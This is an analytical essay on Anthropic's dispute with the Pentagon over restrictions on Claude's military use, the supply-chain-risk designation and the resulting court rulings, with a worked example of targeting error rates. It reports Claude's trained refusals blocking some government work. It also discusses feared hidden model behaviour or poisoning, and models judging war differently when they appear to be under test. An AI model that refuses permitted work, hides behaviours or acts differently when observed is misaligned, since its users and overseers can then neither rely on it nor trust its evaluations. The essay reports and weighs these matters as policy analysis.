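A company's contractual limit on weapons work is stronger if the other party wants the limit. A promise to the Pentagon is weak protection if the Pentagon would happily release the company from it, so employees would be better partners. DeepMind's staff could seek a collective agreement on military work, but under British law the courts cannot enforce such an agreement unless it says in writing that they can.

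Turner spent his holidays writing a 25-page plan for a review body. It would have had seven seats, two of them for Google's cloud business, and could have delayed a contract by at most ten days. Executives could have overruled it, but a yearly report to AI staff would have disclosed when they did, and they could not have dissolved it without advance notice. Hassabis referred the plan to senior policy staff, who never gave Turner an assessment. A weakness of the plan was that it relied on the chief scientist to appoint the reviewers. Dean, who held that post, left Google in August 2026.

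A shared industry standard would most directly address the competition that Google gave as its reason for withdrawing the pledge. If every leading developer refused the same use, none would lose the sale to a rival. But the 2018 Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge was already a shared standard, and it had no means of enforcement. Competitors who agree not to sell something may also face antitrust claims. Shared standards can also loosen, as when OpenAI and xAI accepted "any lawful use" and made it easier for Google to do the same.

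Turner concludes that society needs binding contracts, independent auditors and eventually legislation, because well-meaning executives do not reliably stand firm. His disappointment over his own failed campaign may bias him, but that failure is decent evidence for his point about executives.

Any of these arrangements would also make the company a less attractive supplier. Pentagon officials hesitated over Google because they feared it might walk away, and a limit that its managers could not lift would worry them more. A company that wants its limit to last has to be willing to lose the contract, and Google was unwilling to do that by 2026.

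## Anthropic's two restrictions on military use of Claude

In February 2026, Anthropic risked losing Pentagon business by refusing to drop two restrictions on how the American armed forces may use Claude. Google had been unwilling to lose such business over weapons. Anthropic told the Pentagon that its product was not good enough to choose targets, whereas Motorola had not wanted its chips in landmines however well the chips worked. A company may well know more about its product's faults than the buyer or the legislature, but it is less clear that this knowledge entitles the company to forbid a lawful use.

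### What the Pentagon could do with Claude

Anthropic wanted the Pentagon as a customer. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the company was the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. The permitted uses included operational planning, so Claude could help officers plan an attack.

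The terms for military users were looser than those for the public, but they always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

These restrictions did not seem to worry the Pentagon at first. While they were in force, one of its agencies cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work after vetting the company for 18 months, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

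### The negotiations from autumn 2025 to March 2026

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and to let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

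Amodei negotiated mainly with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that in an early conversation Michael asked about a hypersonic missile attack on the United States that Claude could help stop, and that Amodei's answer outraged him. The two sides have given very different accounts of the missile question, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Michael later testified that on 4 December Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company "in real time" to get an exception to one of its restrictions. The district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

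Whichever account is right, a short, general restriction has a weakness, because nobody can negotiate an exception while a missile is in the air. A developer willing to support missile defence has to write an exception for it into the contract beforehand.

In a long email on 15 January, Amodei explained his proposed guardrails and wrote that they came from Anthropic's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". He added that he was not second-guessing the Pentagon's expertise in running its operations. Michael called the guardrails "just not workable" and denied that the military distinguishes between defensive and offensive weapons, according to The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026).

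Michael had a point, because a gun that protects a base from drones can usually fire at people too. But the Pentagon's directive does not require senior review for supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles, so the department already makes a similar distinction.

On 15 February Amodei wrote to Michael that some of Anthropic's intent "may have gotten lost" in the exchange of legal drafts (Internal Tech Emails, *Anthropic and Dario Amodei*, 2026). Hegseth met Amodei nine days later, called the company's concerns "understandable", and gave it until 27 February to accept the Pentagon's clause. The Pentagon then sent new contract language, which Anthropic said had "made virtually no progress" on either restriction (Fortune, *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands*, 2026). Amodei published his refusal on 26 February.

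That day the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote that the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, DW reported. He still insisted that the military be allowed to use Claude for "all lawful purposes".

If Anthropic and the Pentagon both meant what they said, they agreed about what the military should do with Claude in 2026. Their dispute was over whether the Pentagon had to promise to stick to that. A promise would have had little immediate effect on the Pentagon, but it would have bound later officials and set a precedent for other suppliers. Anthropic had no reason to rely on a spokesman's post that a successor could contradict.

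The Pentagon responded to the refusal by excluding Anthropic from defence work, which led to the court cases. Even so, Michael told Amodei in an email on 4 March that the two sides were "very close". Financial disclosures show that Michael held stock in xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors.

### Contract terms and trained refusals

The two restrictions were terms in a usage policy, which Anthropic had no technical means to enforce or monitor, but other accounts suggest that they were more than policy terms. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) described them as both contract terms and safeguards built into the models. In September the majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) also emphasised training, pointing out that Anthropic trains Claude to follow a "constitution" of principles and to refuse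 some tasks outright, such as making biological weapons. It found that trained restrictions had stopped Claude from doing work for government users more than once. The federal appeals court ruled against Anthropic in a parallel case, and the company has asked for a rehearing, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

These accounts are compatible. A contract can prohibit autonomous warfare while the model declines, for separate reasons, a request that the contract allows. The best-documented refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, did not involve weapons. But a commander has more reason to fear a trained refusal than a contract term, because a contract term cannot interrupt a mission.

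The Pentagon tests each new Claude model, without supervision from Anthropic, on prompts that imitate real work. These tests should reveal frequent refusals of ordinary military tasks but could miss rare ones.

### A limit based on reliability and a limit based on rights

Amodei objected to fully autonomous weapons because today's frontier models are "simply not reliable enough" to power them, and he said Anthropic would not knowingly supply a product that endangered American troops and civilians. He also argued that without proper oversight these weapons could not match the judgment of trained soldiers, and that the necessary guardrails did not exist yet. He does not object to autonomous weapons in principle. He wrote that partially autonomous weapons, such as those in Ukraine, are "vital to the defense of democracy", and that even fully autonomous ones "may prove critical for our national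 defense". Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make the models more reliable, but according to Amodei, the Pentagon did not accept.

The case against mass surveillance is mainly about rights. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. Amodei argues that AI could easily assemble these scattered records into a picture of any person's life, and that the law has not caught up. In the transcript *Full interview Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei on Pentagon feud*, he says that such mass analysis is legal but was not useful before AI. He also told the Pentagon that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Fixing this reliability problem would not remove the main objection, because a more capable model would make the surveillance worse.

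The restriction on weapons could therefore lapse as models improve, while the restriction on surveillance would remain until the law changes. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum thread *Anthropic statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions* called the weapons restriction a "not wrong but early" position and inferred that Anthropic would happily supply weapons with no human in the loop once its models were reliable. The inference goes slightly too far, since Amodei also asked for oversight and guardrails. But anyone who supports Anthropic because they think machines should never decide to kill holds a view that the company does not express.

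Amodei has also given a reason for restricting autonomous weapons that would still apply if the models improved. According to a Times of Israel blog post by Yudilevich, he has spoken in interviews of an army of millions of drones or robots operating without human oversight, and asked what norms would govern it. In an essay that January, he had called for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI within democracies. Soldiers can refuse an unlawful order, but a perfectly reliable drone army would carry it out, so this concern grows as the weapons improve.

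Pentagon officials who read both the emails and the essay could reasonably wonder whether any test result would satisfy Anthropic. The company could have said what evidence would lead it to lift the weapons restriction, but Amodei's statement contains no error rate or test that Claude would have to pass.

### What a combat simulation found

Some public evidence supports the claim that language models make poor decisions about targets. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) describes 90 simulated crises in three regions, in which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 acted as nations and chose actions over several turns. It measures how often the models attacked civilian objects and how much civilian harm they tolerated, using a score based on the casualty estimates in American military doctrine.

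All three models breached the rule of distinction by attacking civilian objects, at rates between 16.7% and 66.7%. LLaMA 3.1 averaged 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90. The average casualty score rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. Some of this rise may reflect the crises themselves, because human commanders might also accept more harm as a war escalates.

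The study is limited evidence for Anthropic's position. It did not test Claude, and the makers of the models it did test have since released better ones. None of the models had been adapted for military use, and Drinkall does not claim to predict how adapted versions would behave. He compares the models with each other but not with human planners. The gap between LLaMA and Gemini also makes it harder to generalise about "frontier AI systems". One chose almost four times as many civilian targets as the other, so the Pentagon needs to know how Claude in particular performs.

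The study is also more relevant to the uses Anthropic allowed than to those it forbade, because Drinkall is mainly concerned with software that proposes courses of action to commanders, and Anthropic permitted operational planning. If Claude tended to propose unlawful targets, that would be a problem even if an officer approved each strike, and the restriction on autonomous warfare would not address it.

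### An example with 10,000 objects

The reliability argument is easier to judge with numbers. Suppose an autonomous weapon system searches an area containing 10,000 objects, of which 100 are military targets. If it detects 95% of the real targets and mistakes 1% of the other objects for targets, it would flag 95 real targets and 99 objects that are not targets.

The system finds 95 of the 100 targets. It also flags 99 of the 9,900 other objects, a false alarm rate of 1%. If it attacks everything it flags, it makes 194 attacks, and 51% of them hit the wrong object. Most of the objects are not targets, so even a low false alarm rate produces many mistakes. To bring wrong attacks down to one in twenty, engineers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 1% to about 0.05%.

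The share of attacks that are wrong depends as much on the setting as on the software. If 5,000 of the 10,000 objects were military, as they might be around a large armoured force, the same system would make 4,750 correct attacks and 50 wrong ones. This is one reason for the ICRC's proposed limits on place and type of target, and a reason to distrust any single accuracy figure.

Now add a person who checks each of the 194 objects before the weapon fires. A careful reviewer might reject 90% of the false alarms and mistakenly reject 5% of the real targets. A reviewer who defers to the machine might approve every real target and reject only 10% of the false alarms. The reviewers' percentages are invented, like the rest of the example, but they show how much depends on the reviewer:

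| Arrangement | Correct attacks | Wrong attacks | Share of attacks that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 95 | 99 | 51% |
| Careful reviewer | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| Reviewer who defers to the machine | 95 | 89 | 48% |

The careful reviewer prevents 89 wrong attacks but also stops five correct ones. The deferential reviewer barely changes the result but makes a human formally responsible for it.

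Time pressure pushes careful reviewers to defer to the list. If the reviewer spends two minutes on each object, the whole list takes almost six and a half hours, and many of the targets will have moved by then. At 20 seconds each, it takes just over an hour, but the reviewer can do little more than glance at each picture.

Anthropic's restriction would forbid only the arrangement without a reviewer and allow the one with a deferential reviewer, although the two produce almost the same number of wrong attacks. The restriction relies on a person's involvement as a substitute for reliability, which works only if that person has the time and information to disagree with the machine. A contract that addressed the problem directly would also set a minimum review time, or require the Pentagon to record how often reviewers reject the machine's suggestions.

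### The Pentagon can test models, and people make mistakes too

The most obvious reply to Anthropic is that the armed forces already test their weapons and may know better than Anthropic how well Claude performs a military task. Yudilevich quotes Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, as saying that the American military had used autonomous weapon systems for more than 40 years. These systems passed the Pentagon's tests.

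But the older systems are a weak precedent for a language model. A ship's gun that fires at fast incoming missiles has a narrow job, and engineers can test most of the situations it will face. A general-purpose model accepts almost any input, so tests cover a much smaller share of the situations it could face. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) also reports that models' judgments about war change during such tests. If something similar happens with targeting, good test results would be weaker evidence of how a model would act in combat.

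The Pentagon has not been consistent about this. In his memorandum justifying Anthropic's exclusion, Michael described AI models as "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and warned of hidden biases. If officials believe this, they have a reason to keep any company's model away from decisions to fire, but if they think their tests can find these faults, they have less reason to fear Claude.

Engineers can also make a system more reliable without adding a person. Suppose the weapon in the example had to confirm each target with a second sensor that had the same error rates but made its errors independently. It would make about 90 correct attacks and one wrong one, which is far better than the result with the careful reviewer. Anthropic's restriction would still forbid this weapon. In practice the sensors would share some errors, because a decoy that fools one may fool the other. If the second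 sensor repeated half of the first one's false alarms, about 50 wrong attacks would remain.

The other main reply is that people also make mistakes. Soldiers are tired, frightened and short of time, and sometimes kill civilians. If soldiers without any software mistook 2% of the 9,900 other objects for targets, they would attack 198 wrong objects, twice as many as the machine. If the machine is more accurate than the people it replaces, forbidding it could lead to more civilian deaths.

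This is a good argument against any claim that machines must be nearly perfect. Amodei contrasts the machines with the judgment of professional troops, but he does not say how often those troops are wrong. Any fair test of reliability has to compare the machines with people.

But the Pentagon can also use the software with a careful reviewer, instead of relying on unaided soldiers or an unsupervised machine. In the example, the reviewer reduces the wrong attacks to ten, and Anthropic's restriction allows this arrangement. Human error is therefore a good argument against the restriction only where there is no time for review, as when a ship faces many missiles at once, or where jamming prevents it.

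Machines also fail differently from soldiers. If one soldier misjudges a type of vehicle, another may not, but thousands of drones running the same model will tend to make the same mistake on the same day. An average error rate doesn't reflect this. An army could reduce the danger by fielding a few drones at first and watching them closely, which would also help gather the evidence that both sides lack.

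A harder objection to answer is that, even if Claude is unreliable, Anthropic could disclose the faults it knows about and let the Pentagon decide whether to accept the risk. Commanders routinely accept risks to their own troops, and elected officials answer to voters for their decisions. In the emails, Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers if it decided that Anthropic was the wrong one, so he recognised that the government had the final choice of tools.

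A warning does not protect the civilians near the target, who have no say in whether the Pentagon accepts the risk. A supplier that expects its product to kill some of them by mistake has an ordinary moral reason not to sell it for that purpose. But this reason depends on Anthropic being right about Claude's reliability. If the Pentagon had good evidence that a weapon built around Claude made fewer mistakes than its soldiers, Anthropic would have to argue instead from oversight or the danger of a drone army. Those are political judgments, and an AI company has no special expertise in making them.

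Accepting the offer of joint research would probably have been the best way to settle the dispute. The Pentagon has the military data, and Anthropic knows how its model works and fails. They could have agreed in advance on tests, including a comparison with human crews and trials under jamming and deception. A contract could then have lifted the restriction for each type of weapon that passed. This would have answered the complaint that Anthropic wanted a permanent veto, as long as someone other than Anthropic judged the results.

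### How the restriction compares with the Geneva text

Anthropic has worded its restriction on autonomous weapons in two ways. Its usage policy prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare", while Amodei wrote of "fully autonomous weapons", meaning weapons that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate selecting and engaging targets. In the sort of use at stake, as the D.C. Circuit's majority describes it, Claude would identify an object as a military target, decide that it met the criteria for an attack, and launch the strike.

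The states in Geneva did not agree on a description of an autonomous weapon until September 2026, seven months after Amodei's statement. Their description depends on what a weapon can do, while Amodei's narrower definition covers a weapon only when nobody is in the loop. A ship's gun that selects which missiles to shoot at by itself while a sailor watches would fit the Geneva description but, on the most natural reading, would not be "fully autonomous" under Amodei's definition.

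Lawyers could argue either way about whether Anthropic's wording covers the jammed drone that picks a second truck. An operator chose the original truck, so a human was not out of the loop "entirely", but the software chose the truck that the drone destroyed. The drone is autonomous under the Geneva description because it was able to choose a target itself. Amodei approved of the partially autonomous weapons in Ukraine, but that does not settle the question because some Ukrainian drones reportedly select their own targets.

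Anthropic's restriction was stricter than the Geneva text in another respect, because it forbade the use of Claude in every weapon that met its definition, even one that attacked only warships. The word "lethal" in the usage policy might exempt a weapon that destroys only uncrewed drones, but Anthropic would have done better to state this exception explicitly.

The final Geneva text no longer mentions reliability, so Anthropic can use the text's description of an autonomous weapon but would have to set its own reliability standard or agree on one with the customer.

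## The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic and the court rulings

When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and did not suggest that the model was unsafe or open to tampering. But he said that if Anthropic did not accept "all lawful uses" by five o'clock that Friday, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a formal finding that excludes a supplier from defence work, and would also stop it from working with other agencies. Alternatively, he said he might use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. This account comes from Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, and the government did not dispute it before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

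The threats to exclude Anthropic and to compel it to supply Claude are in tension, because a government excludes a supplier when its product endangers military systems and compels one when the armed forces cannot do without the product. Hegseth could reply that Claude was valuable on his terms and unacceptable on Anthropic's. That is a coherent bargaining position, but it is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage, because a company forced to deliver software has more reason to tamper with it than a willing seller.

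### The designation under two statutes

Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, in a social media post, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, although departments such as the Pentagon would have six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the change. About an hour later Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and that no company doing business with the American military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military.

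Michael, who had been negotiating with Amodei, afterwards wrote a four-page memorandum on the risk, dated Monday 2 March. Hegseth signed the designation the next day, and on 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its units 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

Hegseth relied on two statutes that Congress wrote to protect government computer systems from tampering:

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
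|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence authorisation act for fiscal 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| Notice | To congressional committees, with a discussion of milder measures | To the supplier before the decision, unless national security is urgently at stake |
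| Which court hears a challenge | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit |

Both statutes require the official to find in writing that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Anthropic had to challenge the designation in two courts and filed both cases on 9 March.

### The Pentagon's reasons and Anthropic's answers

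Some of Michael's reasons concerned the technology. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if it thought the Pentagon had crossed the company's red lines, and that the model might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also objected that Anthropic had insisted on terms stricter than the law, asked for a role in approving operations, used the negotiations for publicity, and questioned the use of Claude during active military operations.

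The district court did not name the operation, but news reports identified it as the January 2026 raid in Venezuela in which American forces captured President Nicolás Maduro. Michael told the court that an unnamed Anthropic executive had made a comment to a company that supplies operational software to the Pentagon. The record does not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's abilities, the morality or legality of its use, or something else. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop Claude's use, and Amodei assured the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection.

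The D.C. Circuit's majority took the episode more seriously. It said a dispute over whether Anthropic's contract terms barred the use had left the Pentagon uncertain whether Claude would perform as needed. But Michael had written in his memorandum that the contract clearly permitted the use. One question, followed by an assurance from the chief executive, is weak evidence that a company would sabotage its product, though a commander could reasonably resent such a question and might wonder what the supplier would do next time.

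The government's technical accusation changed during the litigation. On 17 March Michael declared it reasonably likely that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk in new versions of Claude. By the summer government lawyers were arguing that Anthropic might "poison" a future model, secretly changing its behaviour to reflect the company's moral views.

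This last version is the most serious, because it does not depend on Anthropic having access to a model already in use. Anthropic trains values into Claude, and testers could miss a deliberately hidden behaviour. Anthropic answered that the Pentagon tests each new model and decides when to install it. The government offered no evidence that those tests would fail, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. If an opaque model were enough to make its supplier a security risk, the Pentagon would have to exclude every AI developer.

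The fear that Anthropic might tamper with its model is also hard to reconcile with the ultimatum. Hegseth had offered to drop the threat if Anthropic signed the clause, but signing would not have stopped the company from tampering with the next version.

### The San Francisco ruling of 27 August

Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California blocked the measures in March and ruled against them in August. Her ruling covered Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the designation under section 3252.

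She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. The legal test mainly required Anthropic to show that its public criticism was a substantial motive for the measures, and then required the government to show that it would have taken them anyway. Anthropic relied partly on the officials' statements. Hegseth had accused it of "a master class in arrogance and betrayal", and Michael had written that the risk increased when the company began to behave in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

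The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin pointed out that the restrictions had been in place for two years, during which officials cleared Anthropic for secret work and praised Claude. Nobody in the government had recorded a supply chain concern until the dispute became public. This timing does not fully separate the two motives, because the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use also came to a head in those weeks. But the government had the burden of separating them, and Michael's memorandum made that difficult.

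Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process. Officials gave the company no chance to respond before they barred it from federal work, and it learned the factual basis for the designation only after it sued. She thought a chance to respond would have mattered, because Anthropic could easily have corrected Michael's mistaken belief that it could control a deployed model. The government had shown no emergency that would justify acting without hearing from the company first.

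Finally, she held that Anthropic did not meet the definition in section 3252. Congress was worried about covert acts such as malicious code, but Anthropic had stated its terms openly. In her view, a supplier does not become a potential adversary by asking questions or being stubborn about a contract.

The procedure was also defective. Pentagon rules assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating the contract. The officials declared that no milder measures were available, but they did not discuss any. Michael dated his memorandum one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the result, which suggested to Lin that he wrote it to justify a decision already made.

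The government did not defend Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic, and conceded that no statute authorised it. Yet in March its lawyers had declined to agree to an injunction against the ban. Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and its claims against some agencies that had taken no final action. Lin also left the Pentagon free to end its contracts with Anthropic and choose another supplier.

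### The D.C. Circuit ruling of 25 September

On 8 April the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during an active military conflict. At the May hearing Judge Neomi Rao called the technology a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

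In September the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had ample support for concluding that Claude posed a risk covered by the statute. He relied on Claude's training to refuse some government work and on the dispute over the military operation.

The central question was whether "manipulate" implies bad intent. Anthropic argued that Congress had meant to guard against hostile states and other bad actors. The majority took "manipulate" to mean arranging, operating or controlling something skilfully, whatever the reason, and "deny" to mean declining to allow. It therefore asked "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade association, had supported Anthropic in court.

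The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. In its view, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term that the department considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation. It also held that the company had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision afterwards. However, Anthropic (2026) said in its brief that it received the determination itself on 19 March, ten days after it sued. It received the government's decision on reconsideration in early June, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

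Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute, concluding that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that under the majority's definition, a contractor willing and able to enforce restrictions on how its product works poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation if the Pentagon finds the restrictions unreasonable. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary, Henderson argued that Anthropic did fall within the definition, but the passages CCIA quotes show that she argued the opposite.

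The majority has a fair point, because Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where the older statute had said "an adversary", and an agency can need protection from a well-meaning supplier whose product fails at the wrong moment. But "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions, and judges often read a general word in light of the specific words before it. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also objects that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's words describe a different kind of threat.

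The broad reading also covers a lot of ordinary software. If a company sells the Pentagon a mapping program for 500 users and the program locks out the 501st, the company has designed its product to deny someone its use. The Pentagon probably wouldn't blacklist the company for this, and the Secretary would still have to find that excluding it was necessary for national security. But that finding would be the company's main remaining protection, and judges give the Secretary considerable deference on it.

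### How both rulings can stand

The rulings have different legal effects because they concern different measures. Lin could not review the section 4713 exclusion because Congress gave that power to the D.C. Circuit alone. The D.C. Circuit did not have to follow Lin, a trial judge in California. Its ruling did not revive the section 3252 designation, Trump's order or Hegseth's boycott.

Together, the court rulings leave Anthropic excluded from the Pentagon's systems, including those that contractors supply. Other agencies may still buy from Anthropic, and defence contractors may use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it offered for defensive cybersecurity work, and news outlets soon reported that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to use it. Lin thought such collaboration was hard to reconcile with a genuine fear of sabotage.

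The statutory holdings are compatible because "an adversary" who might "subvert" a system is a narrower category than "any person" who might "manipulate" one. The constitutional holdings are harder to reconcile. Lin judged public denunciations and a government-wide ban, while the D.C. Circuit judged an exclusion from one department's supply chain, so the government could have had a lawful reason for the narrower measure and an unlawful one for the others. But Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's stated reasons in the D.C. case also came largely from Michael's memorandum. The courts read much the same explanation, but Lin saw punishment for criticism and the D.C. Circuit saw a response to a refused contract term.

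Lin also thought that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the exclusion, while the D.C. Circuit accepted a chance afterwards. Section 4713 expressly allows delayed notice in urgent cases, which explains part of the difference. It doesn't fully explain why the matter was urgent, given that Hegseth wanted Anthropic to keep supplying the Pentagon for up to six months. The Pentagon may have needed that time because it could hardly replace software overnight during a war, but officials' willingness to trust Anthropic for six months makes it less obvious that there was an emergency.

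Neither ruling is necessarily final. On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit panel or the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had given the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without evidence of hostility, and that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The petition was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. However, three cases are a small sample, and full-court rehearings are rare.

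In the other case, the government appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The court paused that appeal at both sides' request until the D.C. Circuit ruled. An appeal against a preliminary injunction usually loses its purpose once the trial judge issues a final ruling, so a challenge to the August decision would matter more. If the Ninth Circuit upheld Lin's reasoning on free speech and the D.C. Circuit kept to its own reasoning, the Supreme Court would have a stronger reason to take the case.

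### May a government punish or compel a company that refuses?

Nobody in the litigation denied that Anthropic could decline to sell or that the Pentagon could decline to buy. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, criticised Lin's decision on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a supplier of critical software taking that business while reserving control over lawful military uses, because commanders then cannot be sure what they have bought.

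This is a good reason to end the contract. The Pentagon could have done so without calling Anthropic a risk, and Amodei had offered to help it switch to another supplier.

There is also a military case for keeping Claude out of contractors' work for the Pentagon. If the Pentagon drops Claude but a contractor builds it into a planning system, officers still depend on a supplier they do not trust. The Pentagon could have prevented this without a finding of possible sabotage, by writing contracts that barred suppliers from using Claude in the systems they deliver. The designation achieved the same result more quickly but did much more damage to Anthropic's reputation.

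Trump's ban across the government and Hegseth's boycott went further than any military need. Soldiers are no less safe if Treasury officials use Claude to summarise documents or a boot maker uses it for email. One way to tell protection from punishment is to ask whether a measure would still be worth taking if the company could never change its mind. Removing Claude from a targeting system would pass this test, but stopping the boot maker from using it would only hurt Anthropic and warn other companies. *Anthropic's Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims* (Calvert, 2026), written for the conservative-leaning American Enterprise Institute, also criticises officials for making flimsy security allegations against businesses and attacking them on social media.

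The best defence of the harsher measures is deterrence. If every supplier could bargain over how the armed forces use its product, the Pentagon might spend years negotiating exceptions, and punishing one company would discourage the rest from trying. But the Pentagon could also avoid these negotiations by refusing to buy from companies that reject its terms. Suppliers that wanted the business would accept the terms, and those that refused would lose only that business.

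Compulsion raises a different problem, because the company would lose its right to refuse. Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to let the government put its own orders first in an emergency, and few people would object if a president made a steel mill supply the army before its other customers. An elected government using a power Congress gave it also has a stronger democratic claim than a company's executives do.

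The case for compulsion is strongest when the armed forces urgently need a product that only one company can supply. Hegseth had weakened that case by saying he had other vendors. Compulsion is also easier to justify when the government wants more of what a company already makes. Anthropic's restrictions on military users were contractual, so the government might have demanded the existing model and ignored the terms. If it had wanted a version with fewer trained refusals, Anthropic's engineers would have had to build something new for a purpose they thought unsafe. Neither order would have improved Claude's ability to distinguish civilian trucks from military ones.

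Pfizer and other drugmakers refused to supply drugs for executions, but the states did not brand Pfizer a threat to public safety or order it to deliver them. Pfizer's refusal may have obstructed a lawful punishment at least as much as Anthropic's terms obstructed lawful warfare. The Pentagon was also worried because Anthropic's product was already in its systems, but removing the product would have dealt with that.

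### The effect on other suppliers

Before Lin's March injunction, more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with fears about the designation, and one partner replaced Claude with a rival model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 and between half and all of its revenue from defence-related clients. The government pointed out that the company's revenue and valuation had since grown, but the injunction was protecting Anthropic during that growth.

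Anthropic could absorb losing the Pentagon's business more easily than a small supplier whose main customer is the military. Trade associations told the district court that their members feared being treated the same way, without any findings or process. A group of 38 people working in AI warned that the measures would discourage professional debate about the technology's dangers. Both groups supported Anthropic, so they had reason to stress the harm, but Trump and Hegseth had made the punishment public and plainly wanted other companies to notice.

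The two rulings give a supplier only partial protection. Under Lin's reasoning, the government cannot retaliate against it for publicly advocating limits on military AI, but under the D.C. Circuit's, the Pentagon can exclude it for insisting on those limits in a contract. A company might therefore campaign against autonomous weapons while signing a contract that allows them. Its speech would be protected, but the military's actions would not be restricted.

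Keeping limits in the contract and out of the model's training might not protect a supplier from designation. The majority put much weight on trained restrictions, but Anthropic's two limits were already contractual, and it still lost. Henderson's dissent suggests that an enforceable contract term might be enough for a designation, and cautious lawyers will probably assume so when advising clients.

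Under the D.C. Circuit's reading, a company that sells nothing to the Pentagon or its contractors is safer than one that sells with conditions, because it has no product in their systems to manipulate. The ruling may therefore push some developers to refuse all military work and others to sign whatever the Pentagon offers. Neither result would serve the armed forces as well as a supplier that openly states where its product is likely to fail.

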